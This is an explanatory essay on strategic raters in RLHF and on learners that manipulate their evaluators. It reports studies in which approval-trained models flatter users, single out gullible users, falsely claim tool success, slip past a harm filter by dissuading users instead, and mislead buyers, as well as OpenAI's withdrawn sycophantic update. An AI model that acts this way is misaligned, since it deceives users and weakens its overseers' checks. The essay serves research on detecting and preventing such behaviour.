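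The median of the honest reports is 4. The first rater can't lower it, because any report from 0 to 4 leaves it unchanged and a higher one moves it away from 2. The third rater can't raise it either. The median is therefore strategyproof, meaning nobody can gain by misreporting. But it ignores how far people are from the middle. If the third rater's ideal were 5 instead of 9, the result would still be 4.

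### How one rater can steer RLHF

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) models k raters who reveal their views of a chatbot only by comparing n fixed pairs of answers. Each answer has d known features, such as its length, and a rater's reward for an answer is a weighted sum of these features. She chooses between answers by the Boltzmann formula with β = 1. A strategic rater chooses as if her weights were different. The developer wants the policy with the highest average reward across raters.

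One of their examples has two raters and two possible answers. The first rater cares only about the first feature, which we can call detail, and the second rater cares only about the second feature, friendliness.

| Answer | Detail | Friendliness | Total reward if both are honest | Total if the first rater lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The first rater pretends to dislike friendliness as much as she likes detail. The developer then chooses B, which raises her reward from 0.5 to 0.75 and cuts the second rater's from 0.5 to zero. Similar lies work against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that tries to help whoever is worst off. A rater can make herself look worst off by pretending that A is worth nothing to her.

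A single liar can do much more damage. Suppose nine of ten raters each get a reward of 1 from an accurate answer and nothing from an inaccurate one that rhymes. The tenth gets nothing from the accurate answer and 0.01 from the rhyming one, but claims that the rhyming one is worth 10 to her. The rhyming answer then wins by a reported total of 10 to 9, and the raters' true total reward falls from 9 to 0.01. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that a method called Pessimistic Social Welfare can fail this badly however much data it has. The attack requires the developer to accept a claim as strong as everyone else's preferences combined. A cap on claims would weaken the attack, but it would also give too little weight to people who really do feel strongly.

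Raters can easily exaggerate how strongly they prefer an answer. Under the Boltzmann formula, a rater who picks the rhyming answer over the alternative 73% of the time appears to value it 1 unit more, and one who practically always picks it appears to value it 10 units more. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that standard preference learning often amounts to a voting rule, most notably the Borda count. The Borda count gives an option a point for every rival a voter ranks below it, so voters can help their favourite by ranking its closest rival last.

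### Why a strategyproof method can be k times worse

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that every strategyproof RLHF method will, in some cases, achieve only 1/k of the best possible total reward. Their proof turns an election into an RLHF problem:

1. Each candidate becomes an answer with a feature of its own. A voter's favourite earns her a reward of 1, her second choice slightly less than 1, and the rest almost nothing.
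2. The candidate whose answer the trained model gives is the winner. If no rater can gain by misreporting, no voter can either, so the method is also a strategyproof voting rule.
3. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, if at least three candidates can win and the rule doesn't use chance, a strategyproof rule must be a dictatorship. The same voter's favourite always wins.
4. Suppose the dictator's favourite is worthless to everyone else, and her second choice is everyone else's favourite. The dictator's favourite has a total reward of about 1, while her second choice would have earned almost k.

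A rule that allows only two winners can do even worse, since everyone may prefer a third candidate. Choosing a dictator at random doesn't solve the problem. If ten raters have different favourites but share a second choice they like almost as much, a random favourite has a total value of about 1 across the raters, while the shared second choice has a total value of almost 10. More data would not help, because the limit applies even when the developer knows every reported preference exactly. This is the worst case, though, and a dictator does little harm when raters mostly agree.

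### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid this limit by assuming that the model can adjust each feature without affecting the others. Formally, they assume that the average feature values that policies can reach form a hyperrectangle (a box in d dimensions). This assumption doesn't hold in the election, because giving one answer more often means giving the others less often.

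In a box, the developer only has to decide whether to make each feature as high or as low as possible. If the median weight on friendliness is positive, the model should be as friendly as it can be. The rater who cared only about detail would gain nothing by pretending to dislike friendliness, because more detail would no longer require a less friendly answer. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) also connects honesty with separate decisions, proving that RLHF approaches a strategyproof rule that decides each issue by a separate vote, in the limit where raters can misreport only which answer they prefer and not how strongly.

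The pessimistic median method works in three steps:

1. It estimates each rater's weights from her choices, with a margin of error.
2. It takes the median weight on each feature, for every combination of weights within those margins.
3. It chooses the policy that does best in the worst of these cases.

If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, the method would be fully strategyproof. With estimated weights, a rater can gain at most on the order of κ√(d/n) by lying, where d is the number of features, n is the number of comparisons, and κ is smaller when her comparisons cover more of the policies that might result. With ten features, 1,000 comparisons and κ = 1, this bound is about 0.1, ignoring constants and logarithms. Raters may still exaggerate how much they like a feature, but they have no good reason to claim to dislike a feature they like, and the exaggeration does not weaken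 the guarantee on the policy's quality.

That guarantee is loose. With k raters, d features and n comparisons per rater, the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most on the order of √(d/k) + κk√(d/n), where κ now needs to cover only the best policy. With 100 raters, ten features and κ = 1, the first term is about 0.32, and the second falls to that level only when each rater makes a million comparisons.

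The first term also relies on the median weight approaching the average as more raters join, which may not happen when opinions are lopsided. If 60% of raters give a feature a weight of +0.1 and 40% give it −1, the median is +0.1 however many raters there are, but the average is −0.34. The box is also unrealistic for many features, because an answer can't be both as short and as detailed as possible. The paper contains proofs but no experiments, so its case for medians is strongest for settings that a developer can adjust separately.

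### Charging for influence

A developer can also make raters pay for the harm their reports cause others, as in the VCG auctions mentioned earlier. In the example with detail and friendliness, the second rater would get 0.5 if the first had not taken part. If the first rater is honest, the developer chooses A and the second rater still gets 0.5, so the first pays nothing and keeps her 0.5. If she lies, the developer chooses B and the second rater gets nothing, so the first pays 0.5 out of her reward of 0.75 and keeps only 0.25.

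*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes versions of this rule for fine-tuning language models on several groups' preferences. These versions could suit companies that share a model and can state its value in money. But few developers could charge a volunteer or a contractor, and Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid payments because they are often impractical.

A platform can reward honest raters by giving them more influence. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026) studies a platform that changes raters' weights over time. The aim is for an honest rater to gain more long-term influence or payment than a dishonest one, while the platform's regret per round shrinks to zero.

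### Planted questions and repeated questions

Raters who want to save effort need a reason to read the questions carefully. A common solution is to mix in "golden" questions with known answers and pay a bonus to raters who do well on them. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) gives two criteria for choosing these questions. The right answer should be nearly certain, because if careful people split 60/40, a careful rater will score only slightly better than a guesser. The questions should also look like the ordinary ones, or raters will read only the golden ones carefully. In experiments on Prolific, a site that recruits study participants, golden questions that met these criteria revealed raters' behaviour better than the usual attention checks, which instruct people to give a particular answer.

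A bonus works well against pure guessing. If the pass mark is 80%, someone tossing a coin has a 5.5% chance of passing with ten planted questions, 0.6% with 20 and about 0.01% with 40. But raters can also ease off slightly, and a drop in accuracy from 90% to 88% lowers the expected score on 40 questions by less than one correct answer. If a rater were almost certain to pass, she would ease off until the risk of losing the bonus outweighed the effort saved. Some risk of failing therefore remains wherever the employer sets the pass mark, and people who dislike risk want extra pay for bearing it.

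For this reason, the employer's shortfall relative to one who could observe effort directly shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of planted questions. Going from 100 to 400 questions cuts it by a little more than half. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, find that the shortfall shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/n, when pay rises steadily with the score. The same increase in questions then cuts it by three quarters. They prove that no contract can achieve a faster rate.

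They also propose checking raters against themselves instead of against an expert, because careful people can disagree about which answer is better. Suppose a rater reads 80% of the pairs and tosses a coin for the rest. If her careful judgments never change, she will agree with herself on 82% of repeated pairs, 18 points less than someone who reads everything. If careful raters agree with an expert 70% of the time, she will agree with the expert 66% of the time, only 4 points less. However, a rater who always picks the longer answer will also agree with herself every time. The employer can catch her by planting questions in which the longer answer is clearly worse.

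None of these checks stops a rater with an agenda. She can answer the planted questions correctly, give the same answer when a question is repeated, and misreport only on the topics she wants to influence.

### Comparing a stronger model with a weaker one

A company can't plant questions among its users' own queries, but it can choose which models answer them. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose showing users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. If attentive users prefer the stronger model's answer with probability μ, a user with attentiveness η picks it with this probability:

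1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

With μ = 0.7, a user who picks the stronger model 60% of the time has an attentiveness of 0.5, and one who picks it half the time has an attentiveness of zero. The company then trains only on attentive users' choices. In Cai and Li's experiments, this improved the models.

The choices alone aren't enough to estimate both μ and η. A rate of 60% fits a fully attentive user with μ = 0.6 or a careless one with μ = 1 and η = 0.2. Cai and Li suggest estimating μ from a few tens of comparisons labelled by experts, but that can leave η uncertain. With 50 labels and an estimate of 0.7, the 95% confidence interval for μ runs from about 0.57 to 0.83, so the attentiveness of a user with a 60% rate could be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.

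The company can still rank users without knowing μ, as long as μ is the same for everyone. It will differ if some people ask easy questions that both models answer well. An attentive user who asks such questions will choose each model about half the time, so the filter will discard her choices. It will also discard the choices of someone who honestly prefers the weaker model's style.

### Peer prediction

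Peer prediction pays raters by comparing their reports with one another, so it doesn't require known correct answers. Paying raters just for agreeing doesn't work. Suppose 75% of raters prefer a long answer to a short one. A rater who prefers the short answer takes her own taste as some evidence of other people's, so she expects 40% to agree with her instead of 25%. If she earns $1 for matching a randomly chosen rater, she can expect 40 cents from reporting honestly and 60 cents from lying.

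The developer can correct this by paying more for a match on the less common answer. Let each match pay $1 divided by that answer's overall share, which is $1.33 for "long" and $4 for "short":

| Rater prefers | Expects others to agree | Earns if honest | Earns if lying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 80% | $1.07 | $0.80 |
| Short | 40% | $1.60 | $0.80 |

Each rater expects a higher reward for reporting honestly because she expects her own preference to be more common than its overall share. The developer has to know the shares, but not which answer is better. The original method, which *Theorist Toolbox* (2026) attributes to Miller and colleagues (2005), rewards each report by how well it predicts another rater's. If raters start with the same beliefs about the population and the others report honestly, a rater does strictly best by reporting honestly too. The method fails if a rater's preference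 gives her no information about anyone else's.

Honest reporting is one of several equilibria. If the developer has fixed the payments in advance and everyone says "short" without reading, every report matches and each rater earns $4, whereas honest raters earn $1.20 on average.

*Carrot and Stick* (2024) removes this reward for saying the same thing every time by paying a rater for agreement with a second rater and charging her for agreement with a third. Suppose the first rater compares answers A and B, the second compares C and B, and the third compares C and A. If the first prefers A, then A is probably good or B bad, so C is more likely to beat B than to beat A. Reporting A earns her $1 if the second rater picks C and loses her $1 if the third does. Reporting B earns her $1 if the second picks B and loses her $1 if the third picks A.

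If every ranking is equally likely and nobody makes mistakes, honesty earns her 33 cents on average and lying loses her 33 cents. Tossing a coin earns nothing, as does a plan in which everyone always picks the answer on the same side of the screen. If each rater misjudges one comparison in five, the average reward for honesty falls to 12 cents. If raters need 30 cents to make the effort worthwhile, the developer would have to raise the stakes from $1 to at least $2.50.

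Raters can still earn more by sharing a shortcut than by reporting honestly. If everyone picks the longer answer, their reports fit a ranking without mistakes, so each rater earns 33 cents without judging quality. The proof in *Carrot and Stick* doesn't rule this out, because it covers only how raters report their own preferences.

*Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement* (Yu, 2026) extends peer prediction to rankings of several items. A rater's payment depends on how many pairs of items the rater and a random peer put in the same order. Under a broad class of models of how rankings vary, a rater is at least as likely to reach any given payment by being honest as by lying, so even people who dislike risk have reason to be honest.

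### Peer prediction between language models

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use peer prediction to train and evaluate language models. A separate model, the expert, estimates how likely one model's answer is, first on its own and then after seeing another model's answer. The score of the model that supplied the second answer is:

log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

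If the source's answer raises the expert's estimate from 0.2 to 0.5, the source scores ln 2.5, or about 0.92. If it lowers the estimate to 0.1, the source scores −0.69. The expert can be weak because it only has to predict what another model will write, not judge whether that text is true.

For the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues used four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, and told one of them to deceive. The expert had 0.135 billion parameters. They first made a model less truthful by training it on 50,000 deceptive answers. They then trained it to favour answers with high peer-prediction scores, using 120,000 pairs of answers. The second round recovered most of the lost accuracy and did better than asking a model with 7 billion parameters to judge the answers directly. The questions came from a set of 37,079 in 85 subjects, and the correct answers were used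 only to measure accuracy.

In the evaluation experiments, direct judging did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times the size of the judge. Peer prediction still worked when the deceptive models were more than 100 times the size of the expert. A full run of peer prediction took 20 to 80 GPU hours, compared with 10 to 30 for a direct judge.

These results are better evidence for the method than the accompanying theorems. One theorem assumes that all the models have the same beliefs about how answers are distributed. Another allows those beliefs to differ, but with modest values for its constants and an error of 0.1, it requires about 1,500 participants and as many experts. The training experiment used four participants and one expert.

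The theorems also cover only a model that deceives alone. In the training experiment, three of the four participants had no instruction to lie, so an honest answer was a good predictor of the others' answers. If most of the models shared a false belief or coordinated on the same lie, a truthful answer could predict their answers poorly and score badly.

### Do raters know or care?

One objection is that most raters don't know or care how their answers are used. Tech Policy Press' *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should Be Held Accountable* reports that job listings for data work very commonly hide the final client and give projects only a nickname or a brief description. Raters who don't know which model they are working on will find it hard to steer it. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied people correcting labels suggested by an AI system and found a weak tendency to save work by reporting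 fewer errors. People with a more favourable view of AI also left more errors uncorrected. Neither finding suggests that people were trying to shape the system.

People change their behaviour when they know that they are training AI. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, used the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts the offer or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. When participants knew that their responses would train an AI proposer, they changed those responses to teach it to make fair offers, even when they could not benefit themselves. The change persisted in a later session, after the researchers had told them that the training was over. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, each of the five experiments had roughly 200 to 300 participants,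 who played for $1 to $6.

In three further experiments, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025) asked whether people do this by intuition or calculation. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* concludes that intuition explains their decisions better. The median and VCG payments remove the gain from a calculated lie, so they may have little effect on someone who acts out of habit or a sense of fairness.

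Workers also have reasons to care about the result. In a survey of US data workers published by CWA, a trade union, 52% believed they were training AI to replace other people's jobs, and 36% believed they were training it to replace their own. In a survey experiment for *Labor as Capital*, workers who learned that surveillance data might train AI said they would be less willing to document their work and more likely to evade monitoring. These are only stated intentions, but they suggest that some people would withhold information rather than falsify it.

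None of these studies found paid raters changing their preference labels to steer a real language model, so they can't show how common that is. For contractors who don't know the client, lack of effort is probably the bigger problem. Strategic answers deserve more attention when the raters are users, customers or members of a campaign group, especially because one strategic rater can badly distort an average. A developer can test for strategic answers by telling a random half of the raters what their answers will train, much as the music-player experiment did with listeners.

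Some raters may have no preference to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people often make up an opinion on the spot when asked an unfamiliar or value-laden question. In two datasets, filtering out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale. The filtered verdicts aren't necessarily better, since inconsistent raters may also hold different values. But the size of the change shows that developers should check for consistency before deciding how to combine the answers. They can repeat questions, reword them and reverse the order of the options. These checks will miss a rater who consistently takes "helpful" to mean "kind" when the developer meant "informative".

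### Matching the remedy to the rater

| Rater | Remedy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cares about the model, and its features can vary separately | Median of raters' weights on each feature | Ignores strength of feeling |
| Cares about the model, and can pay for influence | VCG payments | Needs values in money, and is often impractical |
| Paid to rate, but wants to save effort | Planted and repeated questions, with pay that rises with the score | Doesn't stop a careful rater with an agenda |
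| Paid to rate where no answers are known | Peer prediction with a bonus and a penalty | Raters can share a shortcut, such as picking the longer answer |
| Unpaid user who may click carelessly | Comparisons between a stronger and a weaker model | Can discard attentive users with easy questions or unusual tastes |
| Has no settled preference | Repeated and reworded questions, with less weight on inconsistent answers | May remove people with different values |
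| Language model that may deceive | Peer prediction with a small expert model | Collusion and shared errors |

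## Checking whether the learner is influencing its evaluators

A rater can report her preferences honestly and still give misleading feedback if the learner has changed those preferences or hidden a mistake from her. Just as applicants can game a score by exploiting the learner's measurements, a learner trained on approval can exploit its raters' judgments. This can happen without anyone intending it, because training reinforces whatever raises approval, including flattery and false reassurance.

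### When the reward function can move

Standard reinforcement learning assumes one fixed reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, replace it with a family of functions, one for each state of mind c that a person could be in. A state of mind includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The model then needs two parts:

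- P(s′, c′ | s, c, a) is the probability that action a changes the situation from s to s′ and the person's state of mind from c to c′.
- R_c(s, a, s′) is the reward that a person in state of mind c gives to that step.

Each state of mind has its own best policy. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best for every state of mind the person could reach. In that case, someone has to decide which preferences count, because the question has no mathematical answer.

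Their main example is Bob, who dislikes conspiracy content but would come to want it if a system showed him some. Showing it scores −100 by his original preferences and +100 by his new ones. Suppose that the system is a video service planning two days ahead, and that leaving Bob alone scores 0:

| Plan for two days | By Bob's earlier preferences | By his later preferences | Each day by his preferences at the time |
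|---|---|---|---|
| Show conspiracy videos on both days | −200 | +200 | −100 + 100 = 0 |
| Leave him alone | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The service should leave Bob alone if we judge by his earlier preferences, but show him the conspiracy videos if we judge by his later ones. If we score each day by the preferences he has that day, the two plans tie, and a third day of videos would put the plan that shows them ahead by 100.

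Carroll and colleagues point out that changing the story while keeping the numbers can make the influence look desirable. The numbers in Bob's case could also describe a music app that pushes a reluctant beginner to practise until she loves playing. In that case, it's less obvious that the earlier preferences should win.

### Eight ways to choose whose preferences count

"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight objectives for a system that can change the person it serves. Several fail on an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek longs to be a poet but would hate being one.

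| Whose preferences count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| The person's at each moment (real-time reward) | Changing people pays off if it makes them easier to please later |
| The person's at the end (final reward) | Earlier objections count for nothing, so manipulating Bob pays even over a single step |
| The person's at the start (initial reward) | The system holds people to their old views, and pushes Derek into a life he hates |
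| Those the person would have had without the system (natural shifts) | The system can't help people improve on those preferences, and still pushes Derek into poetry |
| The person's at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged (constrained real-time reward) | In most of the examples, the system may do nothing at all |
| The person's at the next step only (myopic reward) | Clickbait still pays, and the system can't plan ahead |
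| One set that the designers consider correct (privileged reward) | Someone has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person, as with Derek |
| All of them, so that no possible set of preferences rates the result below inaction (ParetoUD) | One dissenting set can block every action, as with Bob |

Training a recommender on clicks resembles optimizing the first objective, because each click reflects what the viewer wants at that moment. Standard RLHF resembles optimizing the second, because raters judge an answer after reading it, and by then the answer may have persuaded them.

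Limiting how far ahead the system plans doesn't reliably prevent it from influencing its evaluators. A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps, and it can remove the incentive for influence that lowers reward at first, as with Bob. But clickbait gets a click now and loses the viewer's trust later, and only a system with a longer horizon takes that loss into account.

These examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often. The analysis also assumes that the designer knows the person's reward functions and how they change. A real team knows much less, so choosing an objective is harder in practice.

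### Manipulation aimed at a few users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when a language model trains on approval from people it can exploit. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training. In each round it talked to simulated users, received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and trained on the best and worst conversations. Other language models played the users, in four settings:

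| Setting | What users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful habit they wanted to indulge | To encourage the habit |
| Booking a trip with a broken tool | Not hearing about the error | To claim that the booking had worked |
| Advice on trying something harmful | A good first experience after trying it | To leave out the risks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To endorse even extreme views |

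The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. At first, every simulated user rewarded it, which is unrealistic for the therapy setting. The researchers therefore made only some users susceptible, and gave them background descriptions suggesting they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot. Even when just 2% of users were susceptible, the model learned to pick them out and encourage their habits while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It could still do this when the descriptions did not call the susceptible users gullible.

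Neither remedy worked reliably. Mixing standard safety data into the training, up to 75% of the total, did little to reduce the harm in therapy chats. Using another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before each round of training helped in some settings. In the booking task, this filtering stopped the model from claiming false successes, but the model learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather. In the therapy and political settings, GPT-4o-mini could recognise the finished model's answers as harmful, but the model had learned them from borderline conversations that GPT-4o-mini had not removed.

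Standard tests for flattery and toxicity mostly missed the problem. When 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model scored about the same as the original. Adding safety data made models look safer on these tests even where the harmful behaviour remained.

The researchers instructed the simulated users to reward bad answers, so the study doesn't measure how many real people would. It does show that a learner can learn to give bad answers even when very few users reward them. Williams and colleagues also note that a model usually knows nothing about the paid annotator who will judge it, so it can exploit only weaknesses that annotators share. A model trained on its own users' ratings can also exploit weaknesses particular to one user.

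### Why the average looks fine

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model raises approval from 0.70 to 0.95 among the susceptible 2% and leaves everyone else at 0.70. Average approval becomes:

0.02 × 0.95 + 0.98 × 0.70 = 0.705

An experiment would need about 65,000 users in each group before a 95% confidence interval for this rise excluded zero. Even then, the team would see a slight improvement and probably release the model. If the team could identify the susceptible users in advance, it could detect their jump in approval with a few dozen of them in each group.

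### Competing for an audience

Competition also creates pressure to win approval. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each message was based on a real product description, candidate biography or news article, and El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful. GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people with different biographies, who compared two messages and chose one.

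The researchers trained the models in two ways. One used only the messages that the majority preferred. The other, called text feedback, also trained the model to predict the audience's comments. GPT-4o then checked messages about 1,024 new products, candidates or articles for problems. The paper's headline figures pair some gains with problems from a different model or training method, so this table matches them for text feedback:

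| Task | Model | Choices won against its untrained version | Messages with a problem, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | Misrepresentation: 0.91%, 1.27% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | Misrepresentation: 2.28%, 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | Disinformation: 5.70%, 7.23%; populism: 26.7%, 29.9% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | Disinformation: 5.08%, 6.41%; populism: 23.0%, 25.0% |
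| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | Disinformation: 1.66%, 4.79%; encouraging unsafe behaviour: 1.60%, 1.86% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | Disinformation: 7.78%, 5.53%; encouraging unsafe behaviour: 0.98%, 1.37% |

Most of the problems became more common, but some of the changes are tiny. Llama's 14% relative rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three more pitches out of 1,024. Qwen's social media result is much stronger, with about 32 more posts containing disinformation. Disinformation in Llama's social media posts fell.

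Simulated audiences let researchers study deception without deceiving anyone, and they can show that selecting for approval is enough to produce deception. To test whether the gains carry over to people, El and Zou showed participants pairs of Llama's product descriptions. Participants preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%, close to the simulated result. This is good evidence that the trained model persuades real shoppers better. But participants did not buy anything, so they never found out whether a description was false. One trained model described a watch case as silicone when the original description did not mention silicone. A real customer could have returned the case and left a bad review.

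The results also depend on who the simulated people are. When the audience was defined by demographic traits such as age and income instead of biographies, misrepresentation and populism still rose, by 18.0% and 19.3% on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by 5.7%. Such a simulation can therefore reveal a risk without measuring how large it would be for a real public.

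### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case with real users. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

The update included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI initially judged that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Before the release, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, but some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release process had no test for flattery, and the company chose to trust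 the users' response over the testers' doubts.

The case is strong evidence that good ratings can hide a problem, but weaker evidence that the ratings caused it, because OpenAI changed several things at once and did not report testing each one separately. OpenAI conceded in its first statement, quoted in Willison (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". It has since added tests for flattery to its release process and committed to letting concerns about behaviour block a release even when user tests look good.

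The number of people affected could be large even if only a small share of users is susceptible. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, and 2% of them would be 10 million.

### Do people prefer flattery?

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people. In one of them, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed their actions or disapproved of them. Those whose chatbot endorsed their actions became more convinced that they had been right, by about 1 point on a seven-point scale, and less willing to repair the relationship, by about half a point. Yet they trusted the chatbot more and were more likely to want to use it again. Across the three experiments, participants rated endorsing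 replies 9% to 15% higher in quality.

A chatbot trained on those ratings would learn to endorse people's actions, which would change how they judge their own conduct. But the experiments compared endorsement only with disapproval, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as agreement.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared an ordinary chatbot with a more flattering one and found that participants did not want the extra flattery and, if anything, slightly disliked it. The two findings are compatible if approval rises with flattery up to a point and then falls. The second study suggests that companies that train on approval may already have reached that point. The level of flattery that users like best could still be bad for their judgement.

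Ratings from a deployed system show a similar conflict. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where several of them work. They looked for conversations that might distort a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by confirming a user's story of being persecuted or writing a message for them to send to a partner. Users gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average.

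The pattern changed when there were signs that the harm had actually happened. Approval was well below average when distorted actions or value judgements had followed, often because users expressed regret. But it was above average among people who had adopted false beliefs, most of whom did not seem to realise it, so a thumbs-up can come from someone the chatbot has misled.

These data are observational, so we don't know how the same users would have rated a different answer. Severe cases were also rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations, the most common severe type, a risk of distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand. Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which predicts people's judgements for use in training, on 360 artificial prompts. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change the rate of harmful ones. Raw user ratings may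 therefore be riskier to train on than a preference model built to reward helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, although that model did not remove the problem.

### Four checks and what they cost

A team can start by breaking down results by subgroups chosen before it sees the data. It should compare the learner's answers as well as the ratings, since approval could also rise because the service improved. It can also send the same question with different descriptions of the user, such as "lives alone and trusts the chatbot" and "makes her own decisions", and check whether the advice changes. The questions should resemble those used in training, because general benchmarks missed the targeting in the simulated therapy chats. If a team tests 100 groups at the usual 5% threshold, about five will appear to change by chance, so it needs a second sample to confirm any changes. Finding susceptible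 users can also mean collecting sensitive information about their health or loneliness. Using invented users avoids that, but the team can then test only the cues that someone thought to include.

Delayed judgements can reveal approval that fades once people see the results. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping chatbots on ratings from simulated customers. They also scored each purchase, from −1 if the product lacked what the customer needed to 1 if it was the cheapest suitable product. When customers rated the chat immediately, satisfaction rose during training while the average purchase score fell below zero. The chatbot had learned to claim, for instance, that a television had a resolution it lacked. When customers rated the chat after learning something about how the purchase had turned out, both measures rose. Chatbots trained on later ratings also did better in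 a study with real people.

Waiting for real outcomes slows training, and many users will not answer a survey a month later. Liang and colleagues avoid the wait by simulating the outcome, which works only if the chatbot's claims can't affect the simulation. Waiting also doesn't help when people never discover that they were misled, like the Claude users who adopted false beliefs.

Raters who have never used the learner can help with those cases. The team can ask them for their own view of a user's situation before they read the learner's answer. In a comparison of this kind, Cheng and colleagues took 2,000 posts from an online forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and found that AI models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of them. To measure influence that builds up over months, the team needs a holdout group that never uses the learner. This group approximates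 the baseline of Carroll and colleagues, who define influence as a change from how a person's preferences would have developed if the system had done nothing.

Outside raters have to be paid, and they need the users' consent to read private conversations. They may disagree with a user because they lack context she has. They can also miss a lie that the user missed, so in the booking task they would have to see the tool's error message. As a product spreads, it becomes harder to find raters who haven't been exposed to it, and a group kept without access misses any real benefits of the learner.

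The most direct check uses outcomes the learner cannot influence, such as the airline's own record of a booking. If the learner lies about 2% of bookings, a random sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one lie. Similarly, the team could compare a sales pitch with the product. But someone has to collect these records, which may take months to arrive, and no record can show whether a person was right to end a friendship. The team also has to keep some outcomes out of training, even though they are some of its best training data. If it trains on all of them, the learner may find a way to influence them too, as the booking model did when it avoided lying by talking users out of their trips.
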